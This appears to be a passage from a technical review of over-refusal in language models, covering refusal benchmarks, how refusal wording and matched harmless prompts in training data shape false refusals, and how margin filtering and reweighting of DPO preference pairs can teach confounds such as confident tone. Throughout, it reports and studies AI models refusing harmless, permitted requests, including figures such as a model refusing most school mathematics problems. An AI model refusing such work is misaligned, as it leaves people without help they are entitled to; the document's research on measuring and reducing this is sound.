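In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, then made small edits to produce 200 unsafe contrasts. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without it, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. One version of Mistral-7B refused almost none of the safe prompts but fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4 had the best balance, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe prompts and 97.5% of the unsafe ones.

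Because the edits were small, the unsafe contrasts generally keep the alarming word. XSTest therefore mainly covers the first and third rows of the table, and a model that refuses only requests with alarming words could still do well on it.

A year later, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger benchmark, *OR-Bench*. They had a language model rewrite toxic prompts into safe ones and kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. The resulting 80,000 prompts include a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused. They also added 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89).

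Newer models often refused fewer safe prompts. On the hard subset, Llama-2-70b refused 96.0%, Llama-3-70b 37.7% and Llama-3.1-70B 3.0%. This improvement sometimes came with weaker refusal of toxic prompts. GPT-3.5's refusals on the hard subset fell from 57.4% to 12.7% over three versions, but the last version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts.

Some of these "safe" prompts are probably harmful. The three judging models passed 16% of the prompts that experts labeled toxic, and Cui and colleagues estimate from this that slightly under 2% of the prompts they kept are toxic. The share is likely higher in the hard subset, because choosing prompts that several models refuse also selects for toxic prompts that the judges wrongly passed.

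By 2026, XSTest had become too easy for leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026 on several benchmarks, including FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts. The table shows how often each model wrote a refusal.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
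| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

These figures leave out requests that a provider's separate classifier blocked. For Opus 5, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, nearly three times as many as the model refused. A user would experience both as refusals, but only the model's own refusals are evidence about its preference training.

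*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) isolated the effect of individual words by adding them to 20 harmless prompts that a small Qwen model almost never refused. Benchmarks cannot isolate this effect because they compare different prompts. The study used ten words to which the model was especially sensitive, such as slurs and sexual terms. Adding one of them raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than adding a neutral word. In 98.6% of the refusals, however, the model treated the added word as part of the request. The word may therefore have changed how the model interpreted the request, rather than triggering a refusal regardless of meaning.

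### Training data with missing prompts

Training only on refusals of harmful prompts has roughly the effect the formula predicts. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 84.8% on such requests, but also from 2% to 74% on XSTest's safe prompts.

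The researchers then added to the training data about 5,000 harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. These came from a language model, which had turned each harmful training prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same topic. On new pairs of this kind, refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

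Ordinary harmless prompts are less useful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. The paper then took a version of Llama 3 that seldom refused anything and fine-tuned it on the original harmful prompts. The model's refusal rate on the harmless rewrites rose from 3.6% to 100%, or to 71% when the training data also included ordinary instructions. The rewrites contain little that is alarming, so a model can also learn to associate refusal with the topic of the harmful prompts or the way they ask for help.

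The researchers compared about 22,000 ordinary instructions with just 248 harmless prompts based on the rewrites.

| Refusals or answers after training | Before training | With ordinary instructions | With matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, hard OR-Bench prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Refusals, school mathematics problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

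The matched prompts did much better with about one-ninetieth of the data, though the model still refused most of the hard harmless prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a safety classifier, offers the explanation that a generic safe prompt does not teach a model why a request on a sensitive topic can be acceptable. The classifier's developers paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that were close in topic and vocabulary.

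Preference data can similarly cover both harmful and safe prompts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes data that prefers safe responses to unsafe ones on harmful prompts, and answers to refusals on safe prompts. The rejected refusals came from templates, so if the preferred refusals on harmful prompts are worded differently, a model could learn to avoid the templates without learning when to refuse. Selecting pairs by margin does not solve this problem. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping safety pairs whose judge scores differed by at least 1 point, but a dataset filtered this way can still lack some of the four kinds of prompt.

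### Stock refusals

The wording of refusals in training data can affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 refusals of harmful requests. They varied only the form of the refusals.

| Refusals in the training data | Answers safe XSTest prompts | Answers AdvBench | Answers MaliciousInstruct |
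|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then a reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason, then the stock phrase | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock phrase nearly doubled the share of safe prompts that the model answered, and slightly increased harmful answers on one of the two tests. This is likely because a stock phrase is the same for every harmful prompt, so a model can predict it from anything those prompts have in common, including alarming words. Predicting a reason that names the harm requires more information about the request.

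The style of refusals in preference pairs can also affect how often a model refuses. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of chosen response for unsafe prompts, each paired with the model's ordinary response. The model refused too often after training on human-written refusals, which it would have been unlikely to produce, but not after training on refusals it had written under special instructions. The human-written refusals probably differed from the model's ordinary responses in many ways besides refusing, and DPO rewards all such differences, as it did with the two Qwen models behind OLMo 3's data.

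DPO can also reduce over-refusal. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model fine-tuned on Hausa safety data refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO lowered this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. The paper attributes the drop to DPO's comparison of preferred refusals with harmful answers. Under DPO's formula, though, pairs in which the refusal is always preferred can only make refusal more likely, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

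### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response. The DPO loss may be one reason. All the tokens in a pair of responses contribute to one margin, and the updates for all of them shrink as that margin grows. If "I'm sorry" and the opening of the harmful answer already give the pair a large margin, the model learns little from the remaining text. This would be gradient starvation within a single pair, though it is an inference from the loss.

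*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a curriculum that presented the data in stages. How strongly training suppresses unsafe responses beyond their first tokens therefore depends partly on the training procedure.

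A model that commits to refusing in its first few tokens does so before writing anything about the request, but its internal signs of harm may become clearer later. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful content became easier to detect from a model's internal states at special marker tokens as the response grew longer. This fits Kim and Kim's finding that a stock phrase caused fewer false refusals at the end of a response than at the beginning.

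### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A model might refuse a harmless request because it represents the request as harmful. But according to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), models sometimes refuse harmless requests even when they represent them as harmless.

The researchers examined the model's internal state at two points in the prompt. When the model refused a harmless request, its state at the last token of the request resembled its state for other harmless requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, its state resembled the state for other refused requests.

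This pattern alone does not prove that the model represents harm and refusal separately, because it might have changed its assessment between the two points. The researchers therefore extracted a direction for each from the model's internal states. They then asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", although either push could make the model refuse the original request.

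*HARC* (2026) also found that the two directions diverge in certain layers, and that this structure appears in five model families. The distinction matters for training because matched harmless prompts should help more when a model represents harm well but refuses because of the alarming word. If the model represents harm poorly, the word can supply missing information and keep some weight even when the labels are right. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Its attempt to distinguish them using a model's internal states did not give a reliable result.

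### A word cue or a deliberate trade-off

Röttger and colleagues think over-refusal probably comes from "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react to certain words and give too little weight to context. They suggest Llama 2's safety data may have contained words like "killing" mostly in unsafe requests, but they could not check this because Meta had not published the data. They also say developers may reasonably accept some false refusals in exchange for fewer harmful answers.

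The second explanation can account for very high rates of false refusal. Suppose that answering a harmful request is $k$ times as costly as refusing a harmless one, and that a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful. Refusing has the lower expected cost when $kp > 1 - p$, or

$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

With $k = 20$, the threshold is about 5%. If 10% of the requests containing some word are harmful and the model cannot tell which, it should refuse all of them, even though 90% of those refusals will be false. The correlation of 0.89 in OR-Bench fits this explanation, since a lower threshold produces more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Refusing in response to particular words would also increase both, so the correlation fits that explanation too.

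Differences between developers suggest that policy affects refusal rates. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless prompts 91.7% of the time. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the time on the whole set, which included borderline prompts. Claude's high rate across a whole field looks more like caution about biology than a reaction to particular words. But the test had only 12 harmless prompts, and a model could also have learned to treat the topic itself as a cue.

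Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- **Controlled changes in wording.** If adding an alarming word to a harmless request changes the refusal rate but not the model's estimate of harm, the word is acting as a cue. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita measured the first but not the second.
- **Where the false refusals occur.** A deliberate trade-off should produce them mainly where a request is ambiguous and a mistake would be serious. It cannot explain why Xue and colleagues' model refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems.
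- **Developers' records.** Written refusal policies, and the relative costs that developers assigned to each kind of error, would show which refusals they intended.
- **The cost of removing false refusals.** If better training data removes many of them with little loss of safety, most were not a necessary part of the trade-off.

López-Ávila and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation for the last of these. Their matched prompts reduced false refusals by 28.8 percentage points and refusals of harmful requests by 4.2 points. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the change is worthwhile unless a harmful answer is more than about 7 times as bad as a false refusal. If harmless requests are 99 times as common, that threshold rises to about 685 times.

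## Filtering pairs by margin

Filtering by margin saves computation and often improves chat models. Deng and colleagues trained several models on the tenth of UltraFeedback with the largest margins and got better results than with the whole dataset. They chose these pairs because a clear difference between two responses makes the label more reliable, which is true when labelling errors are random. But if the score used to compute the margin also rewards a confident tone, the pairs with the largest margins tend to be those whose chosen response is the more confident one. A model trained on them can then learn a bias that the full dataset did not contain.

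### The case for large margins

In Deng and colleagues' model of label noise, the better response wins with probability $\sigma(m^* + \zeta)$, where $m^*$ is the true margin and $\zeta$ is the rater's error. Suppose the true margin is 2 and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The error lowers the better response's win rate from 88% to about 77%, so a model fitted to these labels learns a margin of about 1.2 instead of 2.

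Large margins offset this shrinkage in two ways. The logistic curve is nearly flat far from zero, so an error there seldom changes which response wins. The observed margin also includes the error, so pairs with large observed margins tend to have errors that favoured the chosen response. These pairs make the preference look stronger than it is, which inflates the weights. Deng and colleagues argue that this inflation can compensate for the shrinkage, but do not work out how much filtering would make the two cancel.

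The inflation can also become excessive. If the chosen response scores higher in every remaining pair, scaling up all the weights by the same factor always lowers the loss, and only regularisation or early stopping limits their growth. When Deng and colleagues trained on large-margin pairs with a very weak drift penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), the models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 percentage points. A lower learning rate or a single pass over the data prevented this.

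In this account, noise and filtering change the size of the weights but not their relative sizes, and only if the error is unrelated to the features of the responses. If part of the error is a reaction to tone, selecting pairs with favourable errors also selects pairs whose chosen response has the favoured tone.

### Combining several scorers

Any one scorer makes mistakes, so Deng and colleagues combine an explicit margin from a reward model with an implicit margin from a small model that has had some DPO training. They convert each margin into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right. The probability rises in a straight line from 0 at a margin of −2 to 1 at an upper limit. They then combine the probabilities:

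$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1 - p_i)}$$

If two scorers each give a pair a probability of 80%, the combined probability is $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04)$, or 94%. A very low probability from either scorer is usually enough to exclude the pair.

The formula assumes that the scorers' errors are independent for a given true preference. Suppose both scorers penalise hedging, and a rater has chosen a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one. Each scorer might give this label an 80% chance of being right, and the formula would raise that to 94%, although the second score adds no new evidence. Adding more scorers averages out their random errors but doesn't remove the bias they share.

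Reward models often share confounds. All five that Fein and colleagues tested penalised hedging. Lamparth and colleagues collect published evidence suggesting that reward models typically rely on several correlated surface features, and that length is especially likely to be linked with sycophancy and expressed confidence.

Deng and colleagues combined two scorers, one based on explicit margins and the other on implicit margins. The two margins were weakly correlated, which suggests that no single confound dominated both. But the implicit margins from models of different sizes agreed closely, so combining those would almost be counting the same evidence twice.

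### When the labelling score also filters

The two-feature model shows when a filter changes what a model learns. Take the differences $\Delta v$ and $\Delta c$ between two responses in random order, and suppose that they are independent and normally distributed around zero. A scorer computes

$$s = w_v \Delta v + w_c \Delta c + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random error. The sign of $s$ decides which response becomes the chosen one, and the developer keeps the pairs with the largest $|s|$.

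For normally distributed features, the average of each feature at a given score is proportional to the score:

$$E[\Delta v \mid s] = \frac{w_v \text{Var}(\Delta v)}{\text{Var}(s)}\, s, \qquad E[\Delta c \mid s] = \frac{w_c \text{Var}(\Delta c)}{\text{Var}(s)}\, s$$

Keeping only large scores therefore multiplies both averages by the same factor. The average squares and products also change, but the solution of the DPO equilibrium equation keeps the same direction. A model trained on the filtered pairs weights the value and the confound in the ratio $w_v : w_c$, just as it would without the filter.

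Filtering does make the labels more reliable, as Deng and colleagues describe. If $\varepsilon$ has the same variance as the rest of the score, it reverses the label in 25% of all pairs. Keeping only the fraction $f$ of pairs with the largest margins lowers this to $f/4$, which is 12.5% for the top half and 2.5% for the top tenth.

But more reliable labels don't always produce a better model. Suppose $\Delta v$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $\Delta c$ a standard deviation of 3, both weights are 1, and there is no random error. The chosen response is worse on the value in 40% of all pairs, but in only 25% of the tenth with the largest margins. A model trained on either set gives the two features equal weight and picks the response that is better on the value in 60% of new pairs. A developer who checked the labels would conclude that the filter had helped, although the model would have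 learned the same rule without it.

### When a contaminated score filters correct labels

The outcome is worse when the labels are right and only the filter is affected by the confound. Suppose the labels come from an answer key, so the chosen response always has more of the value. A separate scorer gives the value and the confound a weight of 1 each, and the developer keeps the 10% of pairs with the largest margins. Before labelling, the standard deviations are again 1 for the value and 3 for the confound.

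Without the filter, the confound favours the chosen response in half the pairs and the rejected response in the other half, so it gets no weight. With the filter, a normal approximation gives the following.

1. Because the chosen response always has more of the value, $\Delta v$ now has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.36. $\Delta c$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 9, so the margin has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9.36}$, or 3.06.
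2. The top tenth of a normal distribution lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The average margin therefore rises by 5.37.
3. Each feature accounts for a share of this rise in proportion to its variance. The average value difference rises by 0.21, to 1.0, and the average confound difference rises by 5.2.
4. With these averages and the matching squares and products, the equilibrium equation gives the confound 0.63 times the weight of the value.
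5. The confound varies three times as widely, so it contributes 3.6 times as much variance to the trained model's margins. On new, unfiltered pairs the margin has a correlation of 0.47 with the value, and the model's accuracy is $\frac{1}{2} + \arcsin(0.47)/\pi$, or about 65%.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a confound that has a standard deviation of only 0.3.

| | All pairs | Top 10%, wide confound | Top 10%, narrow confound |
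|---|---|---|---|
| Average value difference | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Average confound difference | 0 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Confound's weight divided by the value's | 0 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Confound-to-value ratio after training | 0 | 3.6 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 100% | 65% | 91% |

These numbers are illustrative rather than measured. Exact integration gives accuracies of 64% and 91%, so the normal approximation makes little difference here. With the wide confound, keeping the top half of the pairs instead of the top tenth gives an accuracy of about 77%. Giving pairs weights that rise smoothly with the margin would shift the averages in the same direction.

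The narrow confound gets a larger relative weight than the wide one but does less harm, because it varies too little to change many decisions. So a developer needs to know both how widely a confound varies in the filter's margins and how much weight the trained model gives it.

The filter is harmful because it removes conflicting pairs, in which the confound favours the rejected response. Before filtering, half of the pairs conflict. With the wide confound, almost none of the pairs in the top tenth do, since the value difference would have to exceed 4.7 to make up for the confound. With the narrow confound, about 27% of the remaining pairs still conflict. Keeping a random tenth of the data would leave the proportion at half and the confound's weight at zero.

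Longer training would make the problem worse. When the value and the confound both favour the chosen response in nearly every pair, nothing in the data limits how large either weight grows. Under the full logistic loss, the weights slowly approach the scorer's one-to-one ratio, and accuracy approaches 60%. Checking the labels would not reveal this, because every label in the filtered set is correct.

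If many of the original labels are randomly wrong, a contaminated filter might still improve the model, because removing errors could help more than the added bias hurts. Which effect is larger depends on the error rate, the filter's weights and the share of pairs it keeps.

### Hedged answers and matched refusals

For calibration, filtering by margin risks removing pairs in which a hedged correct answer is preferred to a direct wrong one. On school mathematics problems, all five of Fein and colleagues' reward models scored the wrong answer higher in most such pairs. A developer who used one of these models to remove pairs with negative margins would therefore lose most of these examples. In most of the remaining pairs, the correct answer would sound certain, even if every label had been set correctly from an answer key.

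The same thing can happen to the matched prompts that teach refusal. Take the scorer from the refusal example, which gives harm a weight of 0.4 and alarming words a weight of 3.6. With correct labels, its margins for the four prompts are:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a person? | Refusal | +2.0 |
| How do I open a bank account in my neighbour's name? | Refusal | −1.6 |
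| How do I kill a Python process? | Answer | −1.6 |
| How do I bake bread? | Answer | +2.0 |

Dropping the negative margins leaves only the first and last prompts, which a model can answer correctly by reacting to the word "kill".

These two cases follow from how the filter is defined, but no experiment has measured how often they occur in practice. A developer can check for them with little effort by counting how often the chosen response hedges, agrees with the user or refuses, before and after filtering. For refusals, the counts should cover all four kinds of prompt.

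A filter that keeps only large-margin pairs also discards ties, because an accurate scorer gives them a margin of zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) instead selects ties for their influence on a model's reliance on confounds.

### Large margins in practice

Deng and colleagues found that the choice of scorer can matter more than the size of the margin. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and UltraFeedback. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses.

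| Training pairs | TL;DR | Helpful and Harmless | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Largest explicit margins | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Largest combined margins | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
| All pairs in the dataset | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

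On TL;DR, training on the pairs with the largest implicit margins produced a worse model than training on random pairs. Selecting by explicit margin worked well on TL;DR but slightly worse than random selection on the Helpful and Harmless data, which Deng and colleagues attribute to using a reward model on unfamiliar kinds of preference. Only the combined margin was at or near the top on all three datasets.

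A third score, which measures how much the prompt helps a model predict the response, failed even more clearly. On TL;DR, the pairs with the largest margins on this score led to a win rate of 1.75%, compared with 55.25% for the pairs with the most negative margins. Filtering for large margins on a score that doesn't track quality can evidently be much worse than not filtering at all.

With 400 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the differences on TL;DR are too large to come from the choice of test prompts. But Deng and colleagues trained each model only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. They also did not identify what the misleading margins had in common. A confound in the implicit scorer would explain the TL;DR result, but so would a scorer that had learned too little from its 2,000 training pairs.

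These failures did not show up in the training loss, which fell about as fast on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, although the resulting models were very different.

The evidence on length is more favourable to filtering. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general chat, reports a length-controlled win rate, which is statistically adjusted to reduce the advantage of longer responses. Deng and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of each dataset. The Instruct version wrote the responses in the second dataset.

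| Length-controlled win rate | Random tenth | Largest combined margins | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, UltraFeedback | 12.33% | 19.53% | 17.32% |
| Instruct model, UltraFeedback | 22.74% | 30.03% | 28.64% |
| Base model, Llama responses | 11.58% | 21.67% | 19.92% |
| Instruct model, Llama responses | 31.51% | 36.36% | 32.31% |

Filtering improved the length-controlled win rate in all four settings. In another test, with three rounds of iterative DPO, the researchers kept 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs in each round. By the last round, the filtered models gave responses 3% to 6% shorter than the unfiltered models did and had length-controlled win rates 3 to 4 percentage points higher.

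These results count against the idea that this filter made the models better only by making them wordier. They provide little evidence about whether confident tone or agreement with the user explains the improvement, because the adjustment covers only length and the GPT-4 judge could favour both.

### Thresholds in Direct Nash Optimization

Setting a minimum margin, unlike keeping the tenth of pairs with the largest margins, makes the number of pairs depend on the threshold. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested five thresholds in Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative form of DPO. In each of three rounds, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote several responses to each prompt. GPT-4o added one response and rated them all from 0 to 6. The Llama model then trained on pairs whose difference in ratings met the threshold.

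| Minimum rating gap | Pairs | Chosen response from GPT-4o | Average rating of rejected responses | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 30.5% | 3.70 | 36.60% | 2,978 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 30.0% | 3.39 | 37.72% | 2,931 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 37.6% | 2.01 | 38.99% | 2,619 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 38.1% | 1.42 | 37.38% | 2,551 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 35.2% | 0.92 | 38.13% | 2,542 |

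The number of pairs fell by a factor of 82, but the win rate stayed within 2.4 points. The chosen responses had average ratings of about 5.8 to 6.0 throughout, so a higher threshold mainly selected worse rejected responses. It also raised the share of pairs in which GPT-4o wrote the chosen response, though not steadily.

GPT-4o's ratings were used both to label and to filter the pairs, so this set-up is close to the case in which one score does both. The derivation for that case predicts that filtering does not change the learned direction, and the nearly constant win rates are consistent with this. This support is weak because GPT-4o also judged the final responses, each threshold had only one training run, and Tsai and colleagues did not train a model without a threshold. They also capped the number of training steps, so the runs differed in how much training they received.

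The share of GPT-4o responses matters because, when chosen and rejected responses come from different sources, a model can learn habits other than the intended one that distinguish those sources, as the OLMo 3 experiments showed. In a separate set of runs, Tsai and colleagues accepted only pairs in which GPT-4o's response beat the student's. The length-controlled win rate was 37.98%, compared with 43.90% when the student's responses could also win. The restriction also changed the number of pairs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of source.

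Responses became shorter as the threshold rose, perhaps because GPT-4o's responses were usually shorter than the student's. But a fixed threshold did not prevent responses from growing longer during training. In the study's main experiment, which used a threshold of 2, average length grew from 2,237 characters before training to 3,786 after three rounds. With a Mistral model, it grew from 1,375 to 7,506.

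### Small gaps

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend keeping the tenth of the pairs with the smallest implicit margins, which is almost the opposite of what Deng and colleagues recommend. They argue that the slope of the DPO loss shrinks as the margin grows, so a model learns more from pairs whose two responses are hard for it to tell apart.

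The argument has two weaknesses. First, the slope depends on the margin of the model in training, which is zero for every pair at the start of DPO. Qi and colleagues compute margins with a different model that has already had preference training, so a small margin shows only that the pair is difficult for that model. Second, the slope is steepest where the model's ranking contradicts the label, and some of those labels are wrong. Qi and colleagues call negative margins undesirable, but their method ranks pairs by signed margin, so it selects the most negative ones first.

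Their method nevertheless worked fairly well on four datasets. Reward models trained on the selected tenth were more accurate than those trained on a random tenth in every case, and more accurate than those trained on the full dataset in one. With DPO, the selected tenth gave a higher length-controlled win rate than the full data on three datasets, by 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points, and about the same rate on the fourth. Their method also beat Selective DPO, which favours easier pairs.

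Qi and colleagues tested whether their method was just selecting long responses. On the Skywork dataset, reward models were 75.9% accurate with the small-margin pairs, 73.0% with the longest pairs and 71.9% with random pairs. Selecting by length therefore produced a little over a quarter of the small-margin pairs' improvement over random pairs.

The difference in length within each pair is more relevant to a confound, and it barely changed. Rejected responses averaged 280 tokens longer than chosen ones in the full dataset and 308 tokens longer in the selected pairs.

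Qi and colleagues' results conflict with those of Deng and colleagues, who found on all three of their datasets that training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins produced much worse models than training on random pairs. Both groups used UltraFeedback, but the difference may be due to their scorers. Deng and colleagues' scorer had learned from a sample of the dataset it scored, while Qi and colleagues' had not. A negative margin from Deng and colleagues' scorer may therefore be better evidence that a label contradicts the rest of the data.

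### Middle margins and the difference between margins

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two recommendations. A large explicit margin suggests that one response is clearly better, while a small implicit margin suggests that the model has not yet learned the difference. Their alignment-potential metric subtracts one from the other:

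$$M_{AP} = |r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)| - |\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)|$$

The absolute values protect against some labelling errors. In one example, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2 points while the language model favoured the correct answer by 5.5. Without absolute values, the difference would be 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and the mislabelled pair would look very useful. With them, the difference is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3 for this measure. GPT-4's judgements also matched the labels more often on pairs selected with the absolute values.

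Huang and colleagues trained on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 percentage points for a Llama model and 6.2 for a Gemma model. Their theory shows that selecting the largest gaps can more than halve the number of training steps, but it assumes that the true reward is known.

If the reward model is contaminated, the metric could favour the confound. Suppose the reward model scores $\Delta v + \Delta c$ and the language model already tracks $\Delta v$. The metric becomes $|\Delta v + \Delta c| - |\Delta v|$, which is largest when the confound difference is large and has the same sign as the value difference, so it would select congruent pairs and drop conflicting ones. Huang and colleagues did not test this case.

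A fourth rule keeps the pairs between two extremes. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how closely each training pair's gradient matched the average gradient from a set of validation pairs. They split 5,000 pairs into thirds by this measure and trained on each separately. Training on the lowest third made the model worse at new comparisons, training on the highest led to overfitting, and training on the middle third produced steady improvement.

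Calculating these gradients took about 10 hours for a model with 1 billion parameters, so the researchers replaced them with two measures that are faster to compute, one of which is the implicit margin. They kept pairs in the middle range on both, which left 52% to 64% of the data. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts to 84.0%, from 77.6% with all the pairs. The alignment-potential metric reached 80.0% in the same test, but it was slightly ahead on a Qwen model, with 67.8% against 67.3%.

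Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's usefulness depends on the model, since the same pair can help one model and harm another. Their validation pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so any confound in the labels would have appeared in both, and a pair that taught the confound could have looked useful.

| Study | Pairs kept | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Large explicit and implicit margins | 2–10% |
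| Qi and colleagues | Smallest implicit margins | 10% |
| Huang and colleagues | Explicit margin much larger than implicit margin | 40% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Middle implicit margins and middle loss differences | 52–64% |

These rules conflict less than they seem to, because they use different scorers and keep very different shares of the data. Dropping the extremes changes a dataset much less than keeping only one extreme. The studies also differ in their starting models and baselines, so the sizes of their improvements can't be compared directly.

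### Values that the studies did not measure

These five studies mostly measured which chat responses a language model preferred, and none measured honesty, calibration or false refusals. A filter could improve scores on that measure while making the trained model overconfident, particularly if both the filter and the judge favor a confident tone. UltraFeedback includes separate ratings for honesty and truthfulness, but no study reported how filtering changed either property in the trained model.

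Qi and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, whose Safety section is the nearest thing to a measure of refusal. For all four datasets, models trained on the small-margin pairs scored higher on this section than models trained on the full data. With the Skywork data, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 84.5%.

Such a score may partly reflect the wording of refusals. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classification, found that apologetic refusals in the Safety part of RewardBench 2 predicted the label with 100% precision. A reward model could do well on these examples by favouring apologies, without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The original RewardBench may not have the same pattern, but a higher Safety score alone does not show that filtering improved a model's judgement about when to refuse.

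## Reweighting pairs

Unlike filtering, reweighting keeps every pair, but it still shifts the averages that determine what a model learns. Weights that rise with a pair's margin make clear preferences count for more. Weights that fall as the margin grows make pairs that the model ranks wrongly count for more. Group weights depend on the kind of pair rather than its margin. One such group is pairs with harmless requests that contain alarming words.

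### The slope of the weight

Suppose the labels follow the value, and the confound difference $\Delta c$ is independent of the value and normally distributed around zero. Without weights, the confound favours the chosen response as often as the rejected one. A scorer computes $s = w_v \Delta v + w_c \Delta c$, and the developer weights each pair by $g(s)$.

Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the effect on the confound. For a normally distributed $X$ with mean zero and a smooth function $f$,

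$$E[X f(X)] = \text{Var}(X)\, E[f'(X)]$$

1. With $\Delta v$ held fixed, the weight depends only on $\Delta c$, and its slope in $\Delta c$ is $w_c\, g'(s)$.
2. By the lemma, the average of $g(s)\Delta c$ is $w_c \text{Var}(\Delta c)$ times the average of $g'(s)$.
3. Averaging over $\Delta v$ and dividing by the average weight gives the confound's new average difference:

$$m_c = w_c\, \text{Var}(\Delta c)\, \frac{E[g'(s)]}{E[g(s)]}$$

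If the scorer rewards the confound, rising weights create a mean bias towards it and falling weights create one against it. For the same relative slope, a confound that varies three times as widely gets nine times the bias. The model's learned weight on the confound doesn't grow ninefold, because the equilibrium equation divides by the confound's spread again. But the same learned weight reverses more decisions when the confound varies more widely.

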